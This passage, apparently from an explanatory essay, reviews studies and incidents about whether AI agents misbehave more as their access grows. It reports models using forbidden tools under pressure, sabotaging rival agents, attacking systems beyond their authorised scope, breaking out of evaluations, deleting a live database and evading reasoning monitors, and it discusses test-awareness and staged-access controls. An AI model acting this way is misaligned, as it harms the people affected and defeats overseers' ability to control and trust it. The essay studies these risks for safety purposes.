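| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The tool for interfering was available in every run, so the models' actual leverage never changed. They acted on the leverage they noticed, much as Zakaria's leaders act on the power they think they have. The results warrant caution because this is one researcher's simulation, GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls when interference was unlisted, and models may take a list that includes sabotage and its payoff as an invitation.

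*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave twelve models simulated tools for dangerous acts in areas such as cybersecurity and self-replication. Each of the 5,874 tasks offered an approved tool and a forbidden one that would also finish the job, and the instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The approved tool always failed with an error, and the model then received increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, its budget or its own replacement.

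On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without messages pressuring them and in 46.9 percent with them. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, the average under pressure was 64.2 percent. Not knowing the rule explains little of this, because when asked, the models said more than 99 percent of the time that they were not allowed to use the tool.

Every model had the forbidden tool from the start, so pressure, not wider access, explains the rise in its use from 18.6 to 46.9 percent. The test was also harsh, since a model could either give up or break the rule to finish the task. One of the six kinds of pressure, a promise of more authority, raised the rate, but so did deadlines and shortages of computing resources, so the results don't suggest a particular tendency to seek influence.

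Less power doesn't always mean better conduct, either. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes simulated conversations between agents of different rank, in which the lower-ranking agent was more likely to comply with an unsafe request. Some of the requests were mild, such as telling a dirty joke, but an agent with little power may still do harm for whoever outranks it. Neither hypothesis covers this possibility.

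### The same access with a different model

PropensityBench offers every model the same tools, so it also compares models at a fixed level of access. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0 percent. The correlation between these scores and general ability was only about 0.10. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, but the result does not support the capability hypothesis.

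In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its authorised scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the opposite pattern in OpenAI's own figures, where Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right if the tests put the models in different situations, in which case neither model has a single rate of misconduct.

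Kanchi's newer models interfered less often than the older ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of their 100 runs, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 runs in one of the same settings.

Two confounds make all these comparisons hard to interpret. First, developers change a model's training and its ability together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 percent for Astra and 27 percent for Sol on one test of cyber skills. A more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so Astra's higher rate in AISI's simulations may partly reflect skill rather than willingness. Second, a newer model may do better because its developer trained it on situations like the ones where its predecessor failed, and that improvement is little evidence of how it will act in unfamiliar ones.

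The second confound is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks its rules in 40 percent of real jobs but in only 5 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will record a rate of 22.5 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90 percent of the tests, they will record 8.5 percent and may wrongly conclude that the successor is safer.

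Simulations can also overstate misconduct, because a model that believes it is in one may break rules it would follow if real people could be hurt. AISI considers this awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results, and Kanchi reports a similar problem with Opus 5.5.

Experiments that keep the model fixed avoid the first confound but not the second. A convenient forbidden tool may look like part of a test, so the model may be more likely to suspect one as researchers offer it wider access.

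### When the model and its access both changed

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Several incidents had occurred by the following summer. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests by their developer, Anthropic, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models acted under "the false belief" that everything they could reach was in scope.

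UK AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure what they could do. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the result was "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

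Over these months the models became more skilled and testers gave them more realistic test environments, so we can't tell from the incidents which change mattered more. Incident reports also rarely include how often nothing went wrong. AISI's report does, and 112 of its 122 runs stayed within bounds.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, finds that agents with more autonomy make more decisions between instructions and so have more chances to exceed what the user wanted. In one case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on all changes. The agent needed access to the database to do this, but that access did not necessarily change what it was trying to do.

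### What looking for attempts can show

American presidents who wanted to expand but lacked the means left evidence of their wishes, such as Grant's defeated treaty to annex Santo Domingo, while presidents who didn't want new territory left no such record. The equivalent for an AI system is a log of its blocked and failed actions, and researchers can make that log more complete than any historical archive.

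A log of blocked attempts can show that outside limits, not the system's own restraint, prevented harm. When the bank in Yu and colleagues' study blocked forbidden transfers, Llama still attempted them in 82 percent of the cases that required arithmetic, and none went through. When the bank allowed these transfers, Llama completed a violation in only 41 percent of these cases. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the blocking, but the bank blocked nothing in the second version, so faulty tool calls or different choices must explain at least part of it.

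An attempt does not prove ambition, because a system may have misunderstood its instructions or lost sight of a rule. A lack of attempts is even weaker evidence that a system has no ambition. Seward made no proposal for Cuba because he expected Congress to refuse, and a system may also hold back because it expects a block or a penalty, or it may have overlooked the opportunity. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted interference when Kanchi's list omitted it, which an observer might have taken as a lack of inclination. But it interfered in all 52 runs when the list included interference and its payoff and the reward was competitive.

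Small samples add to the difficulty. Kanchi calculates that a model with no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 26 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

When there are no attempts to study, historians read diaries, and AI researchers can read the reasoning that many models write before they act. In one of Kanchi's runs, Sonnet 5.5 described sabotaging the other agent as "a tempting shortcut" and rejected it because it would harm the other participant. This is much better evidence of restraint than a log that shows no sabotage, because the model had noticed the opportunity and had the means to take it. But about 88 percent of such refusals cited harm or fairness and only about 28 percent cited the limits of the assignment, so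 these models might exceed their assignments where nobody seems likely to be harmed.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which the models were instructed to do so.

### Widening access in steps

It is encouraging if conduct depends on leverage, because a company can then widen a system's access gradually, check its conduct at each step and stop when something goes wrong. AISI's response to its incident shows how this might work. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that it then began building controls on when agents can reach the internet. Ying and colleagues' results are also encouraging, since restoring the rules removed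 the violations without reducing access.

Expanding AI systems' authority in steps requires a way to measure their leverage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes tracking what AI agents may do without human approval, and emphasizes the computing power they can allocate at their own discretion. Companies already meter computing power, so it could measure AI systems' leverage much as the tax share does for governments, though it would miss permissions such as the right to delete records.

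One worry is that an AI system's leverage may jump, and that its conduct at low leverage may not predict much about its conduct at high leverage. The configuration error in Anthropic's tests gave its models internet access all at once. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI made a similar mistake in its hardest simulated network test, which started the models further inside the network than intended. The two Astra models completed that test in every uninterrupted run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so leverage can also jump when a company replaces the model.

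An AI system's conduct may change abruptly even when its leverage grows gradually. With the invented values used earlier to illustrate Carlsmith's framework (ambition 60, inhibition 20, failure aversion 30 and satisfaction 10), going rogue becomes the better choice for the system once its chance of success passes 57 percent. A company that checked the system at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent would find nothing wrong. At 60 percent the system would go rogue and probably succeed.

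Real models vary from run to run, so some may give earlier warning. In another of Kanchi's simulations, a queue of security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's work in none of ten runs when the option was unlisted, in six when it was listed, and in nine when the list also stated its effect. DeepSeek interfered in 0, 0 and 10 runs under the same conditions. Testing with the option listed but its effect unstated would therefore have revealed the problem in Sonnet 4.5 but not in DeepSeek.

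Harmful combinations are also hard to test for. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, neither the forbidden opportunity nor the missing rules did much harm alone, so a company that tested each separately would have missed most of the danger. Ten permissions that can each be on or off make 1,023 combinations with at least one on, and adding them one by one tests only ten of these. A forgotten rule isn't a permission, so it wouldn't appear on the company's list of permissions.

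The evidence better supports the worry that good conduct may not last as access grows, because several models behaved well at one level of access, or in text, and badly at the next. Widening access in steps is still reasonable, since a failure after a small step usually does less damage than one after a large step, and companies can withdraw access quickly. But a good record at one step is a weak reason to skip safeguards at the next. The checks should count blocked attempts and include runs in which the system's instructions have been shortened or lost, and the company should repeat them from the first step whenever it replaces the model.
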